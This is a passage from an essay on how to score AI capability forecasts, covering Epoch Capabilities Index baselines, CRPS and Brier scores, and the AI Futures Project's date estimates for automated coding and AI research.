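The 60 days are needed because a new model gets a score only once it has results on at least four benchmarks. The scale needs two fixed points because Epoch AI may revisit the values it uses to calibrate the index, according to its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page. If it does, the scorer can stretch and shift the new numbers so that the two models used as fixed points are back at 130 and 150. Taking the start and end scores for each gain from the same file deals with most other revisions.

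Such revisions happen. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. The two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI has also switched the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A careful scorer would archive the old code along with the data and report the results under both methods if they differ.

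Looser rules leave room for argument. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the official scores at the end of the year. But if the meaning of those scores changes, the person settling the market may adjust them "as deemed appropriate". This discretion is sensible because a market has to settle somehow, but traders have to guess what the adjustment will be.

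The six gains up to June 2026 average 6.05 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. With these values, the formula for the error of a random walk with drift gives the following forecasts.

| Lead time | Median gain | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 points | 0 to 12 |
| One year | 12 points | 3 to 21 |
| Two years | 24 points | 10 to 38 |

Anyone registering the forecast should add the gain for the second half of 2026 and recalculate. The starting score will be the leading model's score in the archived file. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now top the index.

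These intervals already allow for a break because the window includes the jump of late 2024, so adding a separate probability of a break would count it twice. The intervals are wide but probably still too narrow, since six gains are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Using this window also makes the baseline rise more slowly than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for recent models. A second baseline using only the last two gains would predict 15 points a year, and publishing scores against both would show whether a forecaster's skill depends on the choice of baseline.

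Suppose the index gains 20 points in 2027, and a forecaster had predicted 18 with a standard deviation of 5. The forecaster's CRPS is 1.5 and the baseline's is 4.9, for a skill of 0.70. That would be a good result, but it is one outcome. The protocol prevents anyone from bending the rules, but it does not guarantee enough evidence, because it produces only four separate half-years of data by the end of 2028.

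### How a trend becomes a date

Many of the most important AI forecasts are dates. To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs a current level, a growth rate and a threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple example for the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

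Their measure is coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. If U − 1 grows exponentially and doubles every d months, the wait until the uplift reaches a threshold U* is

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. These imply log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time to another value from the same post.

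| Change | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The current level matters most here, although it is the only input supposed to be observable today. The 1.04 figure is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey.

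The shape of the trend can matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four curves fit the existing time-horizon data equally well. A straight line on the log scale gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a 125-year horizon, while a quadratic gives July 2028 to March 2032.

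Lifland and colleagues are somewhat reassured that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gives similar dates. The agreement is weak support at best, because all three methods feed into the same model and share the rest of its assumptions.

Uncertainty about dates is also lopsided. The wait for a capability is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress, so halving the speed adds twice as much time as doubling it removes. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. His 10th percentile was two and a half years earlier, and his 90th was more than 40 years later. A CRPS calculated in months would depend heavily on that long tail, so the scorer should decide in advance whether to use the logarithm of the wait or to stop counting at a fixed date.

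### One event, one observation

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Their simplest method, a natural persistence-of-trend baseline, extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating employees' reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

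If the event comes in November 2027, the full model will be off by nine months, the July baseline by four and the mid-2028 baseline by about seven. The model's skill would then be −4.1 against the July baseline and −0.65 against the mid-2028 one. If the event comes in March 2027, the model beats both easily. In either case, one outcome would not be enough to distinguish a good model from a lucky one.

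Turning the date into monthly yes-or-no questions, each with its own Brier score, doesn't help. If the event hasn't happened by the end of November 2027, it hadn't happened in any earlier month either, so scoring all eleven months of that year would count the same fact eleven times.

The disagreements are also smaller than they sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Suppose that means 45% and that the AI Futures forecast means 60%. If the event happens, the result favours the AI Futures forecast by a factor of 60/45 ≈ 1.3, and if it doesn't, the result favours Mowshowitz's by 55/40 ≈ 1.4. Neither result should change a reader's opinion of the forecasters much.

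Even that one observation may never arrive. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are calling for one. If companies agree to a partial slowdown, the two sides could argue for years about whether the forecast still counts. The definition is also awkward because it depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it will never face. A usable forecast would name a judge, a deadline and an observable test, such as the share of research projects that a company completes without human researchers.

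### What can be scored sooner

Forecasts of dates depend on quantities that people can measure along the way, which allows earlier and more frequent tests. In August 2026, for example, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was 1.7 times. If they are right, less than three months was enough to give the forecast a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible.

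It is less clear that the event happened. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, says that the yearly gain on Anthropic's internal index rose from about 15 points to about 29. Attributing 80% of that 1.9-fold acceleration to AI, as METR guessed, gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. This is right at the threshold, and METR's range for the overall ratio, 1.1 to 2.9, extends well above and below it. If a scorer thinks the true speed-up is equally likely to be above or below 1.7, the expected Brier score is 0.46. That is still poor, but because the score depends on which estimate is used, forecasters of uncertain quantities should state in advance whose estimate will count.

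Another early test compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in a published scenario, without waiting for the scenario's final events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, the group put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

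Other candidate measures are yearly gains on the ECI, coding uplift in repeated surveys, and the share of research tasks at each level of automation, which Anthropic has begun to publish. Employees who answer the surveys may overestimate how much AI helps them, but if the exaggeration stays constant, it distorts the growth of uplift less than its level. None of these measures tests where the threshold for full automation lies. A forecaster could predict uplift perfectly and still be wrong about the date by years if full automation turns out to need an uplift of 200 instead of 20.

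Time horizons are another candidate, though errors in their level can move a crossing date even when the growth rate is right. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The larger systematic error in the same reanalysis is a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is four months, an error of that size moves a crossing date by about five months, which is as large as the gap between some of the November forecasts.
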